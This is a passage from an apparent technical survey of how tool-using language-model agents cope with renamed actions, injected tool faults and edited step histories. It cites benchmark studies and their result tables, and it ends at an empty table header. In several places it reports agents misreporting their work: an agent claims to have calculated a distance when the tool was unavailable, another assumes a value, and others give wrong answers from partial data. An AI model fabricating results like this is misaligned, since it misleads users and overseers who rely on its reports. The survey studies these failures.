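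How large a high value is also depends on $\alpha$. For AgentLM-13B, halving $\alpha$ to 0.5 raises the value from 15.5 to 29.8, and doubling it to 2 lowers the value to 8.3, so it is safer to compare agents than to rely on the individual values.

A value near 1 does not show that an agent can manage without the old names. AgentLM's 13B and 70B versions scored 1.00 and 0.93 in AgentBench's WebShop, where the performance of every AgentLM model tested collapsed after renaming. One possible reason is that a task in which the agent uses neither name counts as a ratio of exactly 1. Another is that having the old names in the prompt helps the agent get started. A tester who wants to know what happens after a tool update should remove the old names.

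### Smaller changes to the wording

A year before PIPE, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *AgentRefine* that slight changes could make fine-tuned agents fail. In one example, Agent-FLAN, a model fine-tuned partly on ALFWorld demonstrations, went wrong when they changed only the order of the action descriptions in an ALFWorld prompt. They then measured the effect of four small changes to the commands, adjusting the environment each time to accept the new form. All the agents below use Llama-3-8B, and the figures are percentages of ALFWorld tasks solved.

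| Agent | Original | "with" becomes "using" in `clean`, `cool` and `heat` | `go to` becomes `move to` | `take x from y` becomes `from y take x` | No space before item numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no agent demonstrations | 22.4 | 23.1 | 24.6 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| Fine-tuned on AgentGym data | 61.9 | 29.1 | 49.2 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Agent-FLAN | 67.2 | 21.6 | 51.4 | 27.6 | 52.2 |
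| AgentRefine | 44.8 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 54.5 | 45.5 |

Agent-FLAN lost an average of 29 points across the four changes, and the AgentGym agent lost 24. Fu and colleagues report slightly larger average losses because they include a fifth condition, in which they retrained the agents without any ALFWorld data. Replacing "with" by "using" caused the largest losses. A run needs such a command at only one point, but an agent that can't heat the mug fails the whole task.

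AgentRefine, the model Fu and colleagues propose, did not get worse when the actions were reworded. It was trained on invented environments in which GPT-4o generated both the environment's responses and the player's actions, including mistakes and their corrections. The training loss excluded the mistakes. Fu and colleagues credit the corrections for the model's robustness, but their ablation suggests that the number of training examples mattered more. With 8,000 examples, average success across the original and reworded versions was 48.5% with the corrections and 48.8% without them. Halving the number of examples reduced it to 31.0%.

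AgentRefine was also stable for a simpler reason: it had never trained on ALFWorld, so it had no ALFWorld commands to memorise. The untuned model was nearly as stable. The corrections did help in some unfamiliar environments, where removing them lowered success.

### Does the training method or the data cause the habit?

Researchers disagree about whether these failures come from supervised fine-tuning itself or from the demonstrations it uses. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, attribute them to the method. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, then continued with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. They trained each model under one rule and tested it under another, which they stated in the prompt.

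In one task, street navigation, the agent chose compass directions such as "north" in training but had to choose relative ones such as "left" in the test. In the text version, the starting model chose correctly at 80.8% of steps under the new rule. Further supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning instead raised it to 91.8%. In the other task, a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, face cards counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Success under the new rule went from 11.5% to 3.4% with fine-tuning and to 15.0% with reinforcement learning.

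In the card game, reinforcement learning failed without some supervised fine-tuning first, because the original model's answers were too disorganised to earn rewards. It also could not restore a model's performance after too much fine-tuning. The navigation test changes more than the names of actions, because whether "north" means "left" depends on which way the agent is facing.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute such failures to the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, every training prompt used the actions "up", "down", "left" and "right". For the tests, they replaced these with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols and explained the new meanings. Qwen solved 98% of puzzles with the original action names and none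 with the new ones.

In a follow-up test, the prompt specified numbers as the action names, but the environment accepted only the old words. Qwen solved 93% of the puzzles. It could still solve Sokoban, but it was ignoring the part of the prompt that names the actions, which had never changed during training. A tester can run the same check on any agent by giving new names in the prompt while the environment still accepts the old ones. If the success rate recovers, the agent has kept the skill and failed only to adopt the new names.

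To remedy this, Lin and colleagues varied the prompts by replacing the four action names in each training example with random words and stating what each word meant. With the same training method, Qwen's success on the three renamed versions rose from zero to between 84% and 92%, while its success on ordinary puzzles fell from 98% to 91%. Its success in the check with the old words fell to zero, as it should for an agent that follows the prompt.

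Varied prompts were not enough for every rule change in the card game. They raised Llama's success from zero to 64% when face cards counted as 5 and to 72% when they counted as 7. But when face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, as in the test by Chu and colleagues, Llama solved only 6% of the games and Qwen 7%. Values above 10 had not appeared in training, and reading the rule does not teach an agent to calculate with them. Demonstrations with written reasoning raised both models to 86% on this test, even with fixed prompts. Fixed prompts therefore explain the Sokoban failures well, but the card game also required reasoning.

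Lin and colleagues' comparison with reinforcement learning is less conclusive. With fixed prompts, Qwen solved 55% to 76% of the renamed puzzles after reinforcement learning, and 22% to 80% after fine-tuning on written reasoning. Three features of the design make these figures hard to interpret:

- The written reasoning came from a model that had itself been through reinforcement learning on the same tasks.
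- The reward in Sokoban was for matching an expert's next move, so this was closer to imitation than the method Chu and colleagues used.
- Lin and colleagues picked the best checkpoints by their average results on the tests themselves, and they report no reinforcement learning with varied prompts.

### Evidence from tool calling

Later work supports part of each position. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) point out that when action names are fixed, an agent that reads the descriptions earns the same reward as one that relies on familiar names, so reinforcement learning gives an agent no more incentive to read them than imitation does.

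Their results with Qwen2.5-3B are consistent with this. In one test, the model must call the cheaper of two equivalent tools, but the more expensive one has the familiar name. Before reinforcement learning, the model made 24.2% of these calls correctly with the original names and 41.9% with neutral identifiers such as `function_01`. After reinforcement learning with fixed names, it made 29.3% and 46.0% correctly. Accuracy was about 17 points lower with the familiar names both before and after, so the training neither created nor removed the dependence on them. Adding varied tool lists to the training raised accuracy with neutral identifiers to 51.5%.

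Supervised fine-tuning on fixed names, by contrast, often increases an agent's dependence on those names, as the ALFWorld and SciWorld results show. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that replacing tool names with random identifiers hurt a supervised agent more than one trained with reinforcement learning.

A plausible explanation is that most models can already follow a list of commands before agent training, and that supervised fine-tuning on fixed names reduces this ability faster. Lin and colleagues' models mostly used the new action names early in fine-tuning but later stopped. A penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values preserved some of the ability. With the strongest penalty, Llama solved 48% to 67% of the Sokoban puzzles with renamed actions instead of none, but its success on ordinary puzzles fell from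 92% to 77%.

Imitation can also restore most of the performance lost when actions are renamed. Tajdini and colleagues confirmed the drop on WebShop with AgentLM-7B, whose score fell from 78.9 to 5.5 when `search` and `click` became `find` and `press`. They then trained a copy of the model, without reinforcement learning, to match the original's behaviour under neutral and changing names. The copy scored 76.0 with `find` and `press`. It still scored zero when each command had a name that suggested the other action, so it no longer depended on the old names but still relied on what a name suggests.

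### An experiment that would settle the dispute

To separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, an experiment needs at least four versions of one model, two trained by supervised fine-tuning and two by reinforcement learning, with fixed names in one of each pair and varied names in the other. All four should start from the same checkpoint and use the same tasks and amount of computation. All should write out their reasoning, since reasoning alone made a large difference in the card game. The demonstrations should come from a teacher that has had no reinforcement learning on these tasks, and the reward should depend on finishing the task. The experimenters should choose checkpoints using one set of new names and report results on another.

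If the training data cause the problem, imitation and reinforcement learning should both do badly with fixed names and well with varied ones. Reinforcement learning should keep its advantage even with varied names if the training method is the cause. The results so far suggest that the data and the method both contribute, since reinforcement learning does less damage when the names are fixed, and varied names help both methods. The environment should also require many turns, because Sokoban's four moves and a card game with a single answer differ greatly from the task of an agent that must choose among 26 commands in a laboratory.

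## Making tools fail or return wrong values

A tester can also change what the tools return without changing the agent's commands. For example, `take mug 1 from diningtable 1` might return a timeout, an empty reply, or a report that the agent is now holding a plate. Such replies occur in ordinary use, but an agent trained on successful demonstrations may have seen very few of them.

### Why successful demonstrations contain few failures

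*Trajectory2Gym* (2026) describes successful runs as the default training data for tool-using agents, but these runs can still contain errors. In *VGR-Searcher* (2026), a study of search agents, up to 40.1% of 3,609 correctly answered teacher runs contained a faulty tool call, such as an empty search query or a made-up link. After the developers added a program to catch such calls during collection, the share fell to 9.8%. *ToolVision* (2026) is stricter and drops every branch of a run in which code crashes, a tool fails or a reply comes back empty. *VeriGraph* (2026) deliberately keeps a small fraction of runs in which the teacher made mistakes and overcame them.

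The errors that remain in such data often come from the teacher's own incorrect tool calls. Correcting a malformed argument is useful training, but it doesn't teach a student what to do when a correct call fails.

Wrong values are probably even rarer. Tools usually work while developers collect demonstrations, so they return few wrong values. If the teacher relies on one, its final answer is likely to be wrong, in which case the filter discards the run. A wrong value therefore stays in the training data mainly when the teacher detected it or when it didn't affect the answer. Runs where it didn't affect the answer may even train the student not to check replies.

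### The fault-injection layer

A tester can supply the missing states by putting a program, called a fault-injection layer, between the agent and its tools. For each call, the layer either passes on the real reply or substitutes another. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) defines a fault by how likely it is to occur on a call, how it changes the reply, and whether a retry can succeed.

It also matters whether the reply signals an error. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, combine this property with persistence in a benchmark called ToolMaze:

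| | The fault affects one call | The fault lasts for the rest of the run |
|---|---|---|
| The reply signals an error | "Service Temporarily Unavailable": the agent should retry | "Tool Not Found": the agent should use another tool, or stop if there is none |
| The reply looks normal but is wrong | A shop reports a negative stock count once: the agent should notice and retry | Every call returns a wrong count: the agent should notice, then use another tool or stop |

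A silent fault has an effect only if the tool's reply contains data it can alter. Kraishan's layer changes a number by 20% to 60%, drops an item from a list or replaces a field. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, a fault meant to return partial data changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, for example because the real reply had only one row. A tester should therefore compare the real and altered replies before counting a run as faulted.

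The agent also needs some way to discover the fault. If a hotel costs 100 dollars but the layer reports 130, and no other tool gives the price, even a careful agent will answer 130. Zhu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using replies that are suspicious on their own, such as ones that contradict themselves or lack required fields.

Finally, the tester has to decide what the failed call did to the environment. If a booking tool times out after making the booking, a retry books twice. Kraishan's corrupted calls change the environment exactly as successful calls would, but return a false reply. The tester should also deliver errors to the agent the same way each time, since *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) links how the same error text arrives to whether the agent retries, corrects its call or stops.

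### A study that trained its own agents

Most fault-injection studies test models whose training data only the developer can inspect. Lv and colleagues instead trained the agents they tested. They built a database of places in Beijing, replaced the names and phone numbers with random strings, and wrote 12 tools to query it. One tool returns the coordinates of a named place, and another returns the distance between two sets of coordinates. Each task takes one to six steps.

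They trained two agents from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 6,050 samples, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning reward was based 80% on correct answers and 20% on correct formatting. The 880 test tasks used different places from the training samples, and none of the changes in the tests had appeared in training.

Besides accuracy, they report a tool error rate and an Active Exploration Score:

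$$\mathrm{TER} = \frac{N_{\text{error}}}{N_{\text{total}}}, \qquad \mathrm{AES} = e^{-(n_{\text{old}}-1)}.$$

The first measure is the share of tool calls that are invalid. The second uses $n_{\text{old}}$, the number of times the agent makes a call that no longer works. An agent scores 1 if it stops making that call after one failure, 0.37 after two, and 0.14 after three.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at the end of training. Where Lv and colleagues changed several tools one at a time, it shows the average.

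| Change in the test | Untuned model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| **Queries** | | | |
| Vague or indirect wording | 20.9 | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Question surrounded by irrelevant text | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| **Tools** | | | |
| Familiar name, but a new description rules out its old use | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| New discount in the price tools | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
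| Inputs and outputs of tools reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| **Replies** | | | |
| New format, same content | 29.3 | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Backup tool available, no fault | 24.4 | 81.8 | 89.2 |
| Empty reply, backup available | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Error message, backup available | 22.2 | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| Error message that names the backup | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Error message that gives a new parameter value | 29.5 | 57.6 | 83.7 |
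| **Everything** | | | |
| Same structure, moved to medical bookings | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

Changing the format of replies did almost no harm. The fine-tuned agent scored about 27 points lower when a tool returned an error message than when it had the same tool list and no fault. When the error message named the backup tool, the fine-tuned agent regained only two of those points, while the agent trained by reinforcement learning scored as well as it did without the fault. These figures cover all 880 tasks, including ones that never needed the failed tool, so the losses on the affected tasks were larger.

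In one run, the fine-tuned agent asked for the distance between two places and read that the tool now required `mode=3`. It wrongly said that this made one of the places a "sub-point", then looked up a phone number. The agent trained by reinforcement learning instead repeated its call with `mode=3`.

Reinforcement learning did not help in every test. After an empty reply, both agents lost about 27 points. When irrelevant text surrounded the question, the agent trained by reinforcement learning lost 30 points, while the fine-tuned one lost only 7. Both did badly when the tools' inputs and outputs were reversed. The fine-tuned agent scored 39.7% on that test, but this may be due to chance in which checkpoint was tested, since its score 200 steps earlier was 15.1%.

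An average across tools can also make poor performance with one tool hard to see. With new parameter values, the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved 91.4% of tasks for two of the tools but only 68.5% for the distance tool. Its exploration score for the distance tool was 1, the maximum, which means it changed its call every time, but it still often failed to finish the task.

### Whether the demonstrations caused these failures

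Supervised fine-tuning made the model less likely to try something else after an error. After a plain error message, the average exploration score was 0.57 for the untuned model, 0.08 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.37 after reinforcement learning. When the message named the backup, the scores were 0.90, 0.21 and 0.99. However, the untuned model solved far fewer tasks than the fine-tuned one.

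These scores can't come from the formula alone. For the distance tool, the fine-tuned agent scored 0.006 after an error. Under the formula, a score that low would require an average of at least six failed calls per affected task, but the error raised the agent's average number of calls over all tasks by only 0.02. Lv and colleagues seem to have given a score of zero to runs in which the agent never tried an alternative. The scores are therefore better evidence that the agent didn't look for another way than that it repeated a bad call.

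Runs with no alternative tool support this reading. In one, the fine-tuned agent read that the distance tool was unavailable and then reported that it had calculated a distance of 10,343.2 metres. It declined to answer in only 0.2% of such tasks, compared with 12.2% for the untuned model. The agent trained by reinforcement learning noticed that the tool was unavailable, but in one run it then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres. Its reward had depended on correct answers to solvable questions, which gave it no incentive to learn when to stop.

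Lv and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned agent's failures to its demonstrations, in which every reply confirmed that the previous action had worked. The reinforcement-learning agent trained in an environment that returned basic error codes after bad calls, so it could practise responding to errors. This would explain why it coped better with error messages than with empty replies. But the two agents also differed in training method, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the lack of errors in the demonstrations caused the failures. Adding disturbed runs to the demonstrations, while keeping supervised fine-tuning, restored much of the lost performance, which is better evidence for the explanation.

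The study used one small model and simple database queries, but Lv and colleagues repeated part of it with a live driving-distance service instead of the simulated distance tool. They retrained both agents and found the same patterns.

### What general-purpose models notice

The models in the remaining studies were not trained by imitation alone. Their failures show that fault injection can expose weaknesses, but are not enough to show that training on demonstrations caused those weaknesses.

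Kraishan tested six models with one of four faults per run: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a plausible wrong value. A judge then read the agent's next message to decide whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% with a wrong value, and 26.8% when the call had succeeded. The rates for the three explicit faults were within a percentage point of one another, although each fault calls for a different response. Timeouts and wrong values occurred at the same median step, so timing is unlikely to explain the gap.

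Kraishan measured recovery by whether a run ended in the same state as a fault-free run. Runs with a wrong value did so 60.4% of the time, close to the 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs. Failing to notice the wrong value therefore barely affected this measure. It checks only the environment, so it can miss cases where an agent reads a wrong price and misinforms the user without changing the environment. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%.

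Kraishan also compared reasoning models, which deliberate before they answer, with ordinary instruction-following models from the same families. The differences, in percentage points, were:

| Family | Treated the result as a problem | Changed the next action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | −6.2 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |
| All 450 pairs | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

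The reasoning models reported fewer problems but changed their actions more often, and their recovery rate was not reliably different. They may have noticed some problems without mentioning them, which the judge would have counted as not noticing. The higher rate of changed actions fits this explanation. Only the Qwen pair showed a clear difference in both columns, so the pattern may not hold for reasoning models in general.

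*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* grades the agent's final answer, which reveals the harm that a check of the environment can miss. In 2,100 runs with four models, the share of correct answers ranged from 18.9% for Llama-3.1-8B to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V4. The fault made a large difference to how the others failed:

| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer | Reported failure or gave no answer |
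|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run with partial data, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. In 91% of cases with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the affected call at most once, so most of them accepted the first reply.

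Removing the models' written reasoning raised the rate of wrong or unsupported answers by 8.3 points. Kraishan instead measured whether models reported a problem, so the two results do not conflict.

### Separating silence from persistence

Agents may do badly after a silent fault because they don't notice it, or because a retry wouldn't have fixed it. ReliabilityBench can't easily separate these explanations, because its injection procedure produces an error message for faults that a retry can clear and alters the real reply for all other faults.

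Its main contribution is to test several kinds of stress together, which shows their combined effect in a way that testing each alone would not. It repeats each task, rewords the request and injects faults at different rates. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, reliability fell from 96.9% without stress to 84.0% with moderate rewording and faults combined.

The results by fault type are too close to rank. Success was 98.8% with timeouts (79 of 80), 97.5% with partial replies (78 of 80) and 93.8% with rate limits (75 of 80). Gupta also found that a simple ReAct agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while Reflexion, which adds self-criticism after failures, recovered from 35 of 52. The difference of about 14 percentage points has a standard error of about 9, so it could easily be chance.

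ToolMaze independently varies whether a fault is silent and whether it persists. Zhu and colleagues built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and ran each task without a fault and with each of the four combinations. They listed every valid route through each task in advance, so they could tell whether another route existed and how many extra calls an agent made. If several tools could do the same job, they applied the fault to whichever one the agent chose first, so the agent couldn't avoid it by luck.

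They measure recovery only in runs that met the fault:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\text{runs that met the fault and recovered}}{\text{runs that met the fault}}.$$

Retrying, using another route and stopping when no route remains can each count as recovery, depending on the fault. With a prompt that warned about failures, the average rates for nine models released in 2026 were:

| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
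|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent wrong reply | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Agents recovered less often when faults were silent and when they were permanent. Silence lowered recovery by 54 points when a retry would have worked and by 21 points when it would not. The second drop was smaller partly because recovery from permanent faults was already low.

The warning helped considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of tasks when there were no faults but only 5.8% when there was a temporary silent fault. The warning raised the second figure to 27.8%, and raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 6.8% to 43.3%. But in Kraishan's study, a one-line instruction to check each result had no effect on the two models that received it. Zhu and colleagues gave much more specific instructions, telling agents to check whether values were plausible and to stop and report the failure if no tool could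 complete a step. Stopping is the correct response to a permanent fault when a task has no alternative route, so these instructions also gave agents part of the scoring criteria.

Agents recovered best when a failed tool had a direct substitute. They recovered less well when a task had only one route, and also as the number of possible routes grew. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in ordinary task success but only 4.9 points in recovery. An agent's score on working tools is therefore a poor predictor of how it will handle broken ones.

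A tester can check whether an agent reads its tools' replies at all by comparing its performance after explicit and silent faults. In ToolMaze, the gap averaged 37 points, so the models tested clearly responded to error messages. Lv and colleagues' fine-tuned agent solved 55.3% of tasks after an error message and 55.2% after an empty reply. When a clear error message helps so little, even with a backup tool available, the agent is probably continuing its learned sequence regardless of the reply.

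## Editing the record of earlier steps

An agent's state includes the record of its earlier steps, so the state can be unfamiliar even when the environment looks just as it did in the demonstrations. Suppose an agent has issued three failed commands and is now standing in front of the mug it needs. The expert often stood there too, but without the failed commands in its record. Demonstrations selected for success contain few records like the agent's.

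Testers can't tell from ordinary runs how much the mistakes in an agent's record harm its next action. An agent that has made many mistakes is usually also further into its run and working on a harder task, and either could make its next action worse. Testers can rule out these causes by editing chosen lines of the record while keeping the task, the environment and the number of turns the same.

### A running sum with planted mistakes

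Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this method on a task that needs no planning. The prompt gives each of 100 common words a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, adds its value to a running total, and replies with only the new total. Almost all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested were close to perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

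Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, either because the record was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that had a chosen error rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Any fall in accuracy since the first turn is due to length if the earlier answers are all correct, and any further fall when some of them are wrong is due to the mistakes.

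They found both effects. Even with a correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as the rate of planted errors rose. Because of the second effect, which they call self-conditioning, the error rate can rise over a long run even if the task never gets harder, whereas the simple calculation uses a constant error rate.

A turn is scored as correct if the model adds the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. If the record has 57 where it should have 47, and the next word is worth 10, then 67 counts as correct. The test therefore measures whether old mistakes cause new ones, not whether the model notices and repairs old ones, which an agent usually has to do.

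Larger models stayed much more accurate over many turns. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct. But their accuracy still fell as the planted error rate rose, so increasing model size does not eliminate self-conditioning.

### Why thinking helps

The Qwen3 models no longer showed the effect when thinking was switched on, so that they reasoned at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

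Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models toward correct answers instead of likely continuations of the text. Alternatively, the models may treat each turn more independently because the software removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the record. The first reason can't fully explain the result, since Qwen3 models still condition on their mistakes when thinking is off.

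Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. But these models stopped reasoning if the earlier turns showed none, so Sinha and colleagues had to add flawed reasoning to the record along with the flawed answers. Thinking might therefore protect an agent less than it protected Qwen3 if the agent's software keeps all its past reasoning. This is a guess, but a tester can check it by running the same agent with and without the old reasoning in its record.

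Two other remedies had mixed results. Telling models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text soon filled its context, and Qwen3's thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Keeping only the most recent turns helped considerably because a running sum needs only the latest total, but an agent searching a house would lose its record of which drawers it had already opened.

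Sinha and colleagues also searched annotated failures from agent benchmarks for descriptions of an agent repeating its earlier mistakes. They estimate that self-conditioning or something like it occurred in about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. The true shares could be much lower, because an agent can also repeat a mistake when it never knew the right action.

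### A wrong value that nobody corrects

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored the parts of a task separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a ledger of 400 entries. For each entry it had to increase a counter by one, copy a code in capitals, add two numbers, and report whether the code had appeared before. Without any intervention, the model never got the counter wrong in 8,000 steps on either of two machines.

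Serval then replaced the counter in one of the model's own lines with a value ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong value, and its count was still ten too high about 20 steps later. When a line with the true value preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

Both studies find that the record's contents affect later answers, independently of its length, but they show different kinds of harm. Serval's model carried the planted mistake forward but kept adding one correctly, so Sinha and colleagues would have scored those steps as correct. It is hardly surprising that the model made no new mistakes, since the instructions asked for a running count and one wrong value is weak evidence that the next will be wrong.

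Some late errors do not come from earlier ones. Serval's model missed repeated codes or reported new ones as repeats more often after step 200. The rise remained when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error in the record, although this left just five late errors on each machine.

Extra text can cause failures by itself. When Serval put an irrelevant passage before each entry, the counter failed in all 20 runs on each machine, while performance on copying and addition changed little. A tester who adds a note to a record therefore needs a control with a neutral note of the same length in the same place.

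### Corrective gain

An agent can repeat a failed command word for word. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured whether recording the failure makes this less likely, using six instruction-tuned models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 families. The main environment was a simulated office with 12 tools for things such as files, contacts and messages.

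Let $C$ be the record before an attempt, $a$ the call that fails, and $o_{\text{fail}}$ the error message. The corrective gain is

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{fail}}).$$

If $G$ is positive, the failure has made the same call less likely, as it should. $G$ was negative in all six models. It averaged −17.4 nats (units of natural logarithm), or about −1.03 per token, which means the failure multiplied each token's probability by about 2.8 on average. For every model, $G$ was negative on at least 90% of items.

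Log-probabilities of whole commands are hard to interpret, so Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives, one of them correct. The failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. If the models had always chosen their most probable token, they would have repeated the failed call exactly in an average of 19% of cases. The rate varied widely between model families. It was 27% to 43% for the three SmolLM2 models, 3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and zero for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, although $G$ was strongly negative for those too.

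To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, $o_{\text{neutral}}$, that only acknowledges the call. This splits the effect into two terms:

$$-G = \underbrace{\log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{neutral}}) - \log \pi(a \mid C)}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{fail}}) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{meaning}}.$$

The copying term is the effect of having the call in the record. The meaning term is the additional effect of marking the call as a failure, and it should be large and negative if the model learns from the error. On the office tasks, the copying term averaged 14.5 nats, or 83% of the total. The meaning term averaged 2.8 nats and was positive, perhaps because error messages often repeat the tool and the argument.

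Three of the models also repaired faulty Python programs, using real interpreter errors. The copying term again dominated, and the total effect per token was about the same. But here the error message made the models slightly less likely to repeat the failed program, so small models can get some benefit from an error message, though far too little to offset the copying.

Several smaller changes support the same conclusion. Shortening or lengthening the error message made no clear difference, but quoting the failed call in it raised the log-probability of repeating the call by 0.7 nats. Recording the same failure twice raised it by 3.3 nats. When the record contained a different failed call for the same step, the effect on the scored call was 13.7 nats smaller. The correct call also became more likely after a failure because it shares most of its words with the failed call, but its log-probability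 rose by only 4.3 nats on average.

### What to do with a failed call

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely on 24 office tasks of up to six steps each, always choosing the most probable token. The table compares ways of handling a failed call. A repeat is a failed action identical to an earlier failed action in the same run, and a loop is a run that uses up its steps after repeating an action.

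| Handling of a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed actions that are repeats | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Keep both and add an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replace the call with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keep both, but block the exact text of the failed call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
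| Replace the call and also block its text | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Delete the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting the failed attempt produced by far the most repeats. With the attempt gone, the model's input is exactly the record that led to the failed call, and because the model always outputs the most probable token, it makes that call again. Random sampling would vary the output, so the result applies mainly to agents that run at or near temperature zero.

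On the scored records, by contrast, deleting the failed call would have looked like a perfect remedy. Gumaan made those failed calls by altering correct ones, for example by misspelling a tool's name, and no model would have written any of them as its first choice. In a free run, however, the failed call was the model's own first choice. A tester who plants failures should therefore also test the remedy on failures the agent produced itself.

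*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) models a task as $T$ calls that must all succeed. The error rate per call is $\varepsilon_0$ with a clean record and rises to $\varepsilon_1$ after a failed attempt, so the chance of success is $(1-\varepsilon)^T$, where $\varepsilon$ is whichever rate applies. According to Gumaan, Yang found that $\varepsilon_1$ was 7.1 times $\varepsilon_0$ in data from software tasks. For ten calls and a clean error rate of 1%, that ratio lowers the chance of success from 90% to 48%. Clearing the record restores the 90% only if the new attempt is a fresh random draw, which it isn't for an agent that always picks the most probable token.

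Blocking the failed call's text removed most repeats but left the success rate unchanged. In one run, the agent responded by writing the same bad call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. The instruction not to repeat raised success by 17 points without clearly reducing repeats, perhaps by making the model generally more careful. These success figures come from one half-billion-parameter model on 24 tasks, so they are weak evidence about other agents. In 18% of its actions, the model wrote ordinary prose where the environment needed a call, a problem that no edit to the record fixes.

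### How far the small-model results extend

Gumaan's effect was weaker in larger models. Within the SmolLM2 family, the corrective gain went from −23.9 at 135 million parameters to −18.6 at 360 million and −13.9 at 1.7 billion. A line through all six models would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan rightly advises against using the line as a forecast.

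*Same Error, Different Recovery* tested six larger open models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on temporary errors, where the right response was to repeat the call. Five repeated it in at most 37% of cases, and one of these, Qwen3-8B, never did. These five had the opposite problem to Gumaan's SmolLM2 agents. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, repeated the call 98% of the time, but it also did so after nearly every error that retrying could not fix. The study counted actions and did not measure probabilities, so the other five models may still have had a tendency to copy that was too weak to determine their next action.

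Removing a failure from the record can also harm larger models' performance. When an error was unfixable, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the record unchanged. When the researchers removed the failed call and described it in a note at the end of the user's request, the model stopped in 2% of cases. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped in every case. The new message seems to have mattered more than keeping the failed call, because across all the models, removing the call but adding the new message lowered performance by only two to four points.

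### When the record and the environment disagree

Deleting a failed call from the record leaves the record accurate if the call changed nothing. But many mistakes do change the environment, and deleting them leaves a record that no longer matches it. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this with two much stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*.

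The experiment used 319 runs of a planning task, each frozen two-thirds of the way through, when the plan held a wrong value that another model had entered earlier, such as the wrong venue for one slot of a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then continued each run from four versions of the record of earlier steps. The plan contained the mistake in all four. The score is the share of the next few unfinished slots that held the right value at the end.

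| Version of the record | Slots right at the end |
|---|---|
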